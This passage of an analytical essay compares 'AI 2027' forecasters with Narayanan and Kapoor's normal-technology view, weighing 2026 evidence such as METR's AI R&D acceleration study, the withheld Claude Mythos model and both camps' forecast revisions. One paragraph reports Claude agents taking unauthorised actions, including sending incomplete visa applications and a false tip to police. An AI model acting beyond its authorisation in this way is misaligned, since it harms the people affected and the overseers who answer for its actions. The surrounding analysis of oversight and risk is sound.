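| Explanation | Reasoning models | Cheap copying | Chinese open models | Chip-rule reversals | Gulf deals | Prices and spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments put security first | – | – | – | Race: omission | Race: omission | – |
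| Know-how stays put | – | Race: error about the moat, omission of distillation | Race: error about open models falling behind | – | – | – |
| Only training runs count | Normal: omission | – | – | – | – | – |
| Cost left out | – | – | – | – | – | – (both saw prices falling) |
| One development at a time | – | – | Both: omission, link partly supported | Both: omission, link conjectural | – | – |

Both camps failed to foresee that China would lead in open models and that Washington would let China buy stronger chips, but for different reasons. Race forecasters' theory of how states would behave misled them. Narayanan and Kapoor had no theory of chip policy, and their argument about slow adoption didn't depend on one.

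## Do the surprises favour one camp over the other?

The surprises don't clearly favour either camp. Cheap copying and open-weight models weaken the race forecasters' case that a country can win by keeping its AI secret. The speed of progress in 2026 is a problem for normal-technology forecasters, mainly because AI seems to have started speeding up its own development. Which camp is closer to right depends largely on what a country could do with a lead of a few months, and nobody has had the chance to find out.

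### What is a short lead worth?

If nearly equal open models keep appearing within months, locking down American laboratories would only delay China. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* points out that getting an ability first is different from keeping it scarce. Aschenbrenner's argument about rival states depends on the ability staying scarce, and if it doesn't, the case for a government AGI project gets weaker too.

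Kapoor and Narayanan came to a similar view in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They argued that restricting who can have powerful AI gains a few months at most, and that governments should focus on strengthening the defences of hospitals, power grids and other likely targets.

The usual reply is that a few months may be enough if AI does the research. The journalist Derek Thompson finds much of the normal-technology argument persuasive, but in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) he wrote that if the believers in superintelligence are right, the first country whose AI can improve itself "might gain a durable advantage" in global power.

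The faster research moves, the more progress a lead of a given length represents. Suppose the United States is six months ahead. At the ordinary speed of research, that lead amounts to six months of progress. If automated researchers made ten years of progress in one, as Aschenbrenner thought possible, the United States would make five years of progress before its rival reached the starting point. If research only went twice as fast, the same lead would amount to one year of progress.

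A lead of only months is decisive only if AI research speeds up many times over. The leader also has to stop rivals from copying its new models during that time, and turn the models into military power before the rivals catch up.

Even some race forecasters doubt that the leader could prevent copying. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says that if American companies soon train an AI that outdoes human AI researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and maybe the weights. But a company can make distillation much harder by not selling the model, and China would still need chips to run a stolen one. If China has a sixth of America's computing power, it can run about a sixth as many copies, which would matter a great deal if the copies are doing the research. So I doubt the scorecard's suggestion that cheap, widely available AI makes concentrated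 computing power less valuable.

Normal-technology forecasters have to assume that the main limits lie outside the laboratory. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) gave the example of medical treatments, which often need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials no matter how capable the AI that designs them is. He rejected a race to AGI because, he argued, no single level of ability will unlock the economic benefits.

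That is a good argument about economic growth, but Aschenbrenner was writing mostly about military power. Kapoor and Narayanan note in the Knight essay that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. Their case for slow change therefore doesn't show that a short lead would be harmless. They rely on a separate argument for that, which is that defenders can keep up.

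### How fast did AI improve?

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and attributed it to reasoning models. The length of task AI can complete, as measured by METR, used to double every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's revised data, puts the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year instead of 3.3-fold.

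These figures count against Narayanan and Kapoor's June 2024 essay, but not much against their later thesis.

A study that METR published on 5 November is harder for them to dismiss. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in AI as Normal Technology that the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. "Nowhere close" no longer looks right, although Anthropic has not reached recursive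 self-improvement.

The size of the effect is uncertain. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4-fold, and other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

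METR's estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, and Narayanan argues that AI is much better at work with checkable results than at open-ended work. In Seoul he presented his team's tests of models from roughly the previous two years. Accuracy had risen sharply, but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70 per cent accuracy might succeed every time on the same 70 per cent of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on any task. A company can use the first agent for the tasks it can do, but the second is of little use without supervision.

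### Why did Anthropic hold back Claude Mythos?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. Alger (2026), in *What Are Security Experts Saying About Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing?*, reported that, according to Anthropic, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It scored 93.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, where the best score by any model at the end of 2025 was 81 per cent. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. A week after the announcement, OpenAI revealed a similar model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, and also limited access to a small group, according to Open Magazine's *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending*.

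A general-purpose product that its own developer considers too dangerous to sell does not look much like a normal technology. Kapoor and Narayanan answered in the Knight essay that software has for years found flaws faster than people can. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks it. Anyone could download them, but they became mainly a tool for defence because defenders know their own systems better. They admitted that attackers had the advantage for a while in the early days of the internet and could have it again.

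*Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a security veteran's view that the real problem was fixing flaws, not finding them. This is the sort of human bottleneck that normal-technology forecasters emphasise, but here it helps the attackers, because a hospital that takes months to update its software is exposed for all that time.

Epoch AI's June assessment, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, was more measured than the first reactions. It found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but couldn't tell whether the model was much better in practice at finding them. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, warned that Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an increase in training compute too large for Anthropic to sustain.

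The restriction did not last long. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The AI Futures Project dates Anthropic's internal use of Mythos to 24 February, so only 15 weeks passed before customers could buy a comparable model. Open-weight models were slower to gain the hacking ability, and even Kimi K3 fell well short of the best American models in government tests. Holding Mythos back probably gave defenders some months to prepare, which is about as much as Kapoor and Narayanan think such restrictions can achieve.

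### What did the two sides agree on?

In July 2025, people from both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint essay with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen of *AI 2027* and with Narayanan and Kapoor. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists eleven points of agreement.

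Much of the agreement depends on defining "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. All five agreed that AI would be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal at all if it arrived within a decade. They expected it no earlier than 2029, though the *AI 2027* forecasters thought this only slightly more likely than not.

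They also thought AI could beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 and still fail at simple errands. None of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They agreed that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably share human values, so people should not give it control of critical systems. They wanted independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and government monitoring for any company whose AI was improving very rapidly in secret.

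The two sides still disagreed about what happens once AI can do AI research. *AI 2027* expected an explosive rise in ability, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor thought the need for long experience in the real world would limit the pace of progress towards strong AGI. They also disagreed about test scores. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, however high the scores went, while *AI 2027* treated some tests, such as RE-Bench, as good evidence of how close AI was to automating research. In a footnote, the essay quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier admission that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

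### Which shared expectations have events tested?

One prediction has already failed, at least for mathematics. All five expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came more than two years before that date. People chose the problem, so there is some doubt about whether the discovery was independent. But the result goes far beyond the few exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics that Narayanan allowed for in July.

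Another prediction looks doubtful. The joint essay says that as AI takes over parts of AI research, progress will accelerate "but not dramatically so", because other parts will hold it back. METR's estimate of nearly twice the old speed at Anthropic is hard to reconcile with that, though the 1.4-fold figure for all developers fits it better.

The expectation about tests looks right so far. Mythos scored 93.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified at least eight months before the dates in the essay, although this is only one test and the expectation was about most of them.

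Both sides also expected AI to remain unreliable. In October 2026 Anthropic described several unauthorised actions by its Claude agents. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists incomplete visa applications sent through a US government website and a false tip to Philadelphia police about an unsolved homicide. The same page cites a study in which coding agents wrote more code but companies didn't finish more software, because people still had to review the code. Thompson noted in May that American growth was average and unemployment below 5 per cent, three and a half years after ChatGPT. All of this fits the gradual adoption that both sides expected before strong AGI.

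The worry about secret progress has become more practical. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could reach that view only because Anthropic gave it inside access. Anthropic said it had redacted information that might help other developers go faster, so competition is working against the openness that all five authors asked for.

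### How did each side change its mind?

In 2025, *AI 2027* moved its forecasts to later dates, and in 2026 it moved them to earlier ones. The table gives the median forecasts of two of its authors, except in the last row. Only rows with the same milestone are comparable. An "automated coder" is AI so useful that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI.

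| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | Later |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

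AI Futures Project's forecasts of the technology have held up better than its forecast of the race. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster progress in programming agents. In August the group estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed in *AI 2027*. It also conceded that it had missed on geopolitics, because it saw no sign that China's government had merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a high priority, as it has by mid-2026 in the scenario.

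The November change was a response to METR's study. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, there was less than a 4 per cent chance of this even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. They now see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, unless companies deliberately slow down. They want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

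That is a lot to rest on one heavily redacted study. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) at first endorsed METR's findings but then became less comfortable with that position. He objects that the study is about automating AI research, so it can't show whether an automated researcher would soon lead to AI that beats experts at everything else, which is the step that people who expect slow progress mostly dispute.

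Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their thesis but now say more about what could overturn it. In Seoul, Narayanan called their framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one from recursive self-improvement. He thought companies might achieve some form of this in the lab, but pointed out that the term can cover anything from automatic fine-tuning to replacing the world's AI researchers. He did not expect even real success at recursive self-improvement to put everyone out of work.

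On 10 November, the same day as the *AI 2027* authors' update, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Its work will include measuring AI's progress towards self-improvement. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and institutions to change slowly. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote on open-ended questions. They plan to repeat the tests regularly with newer models.
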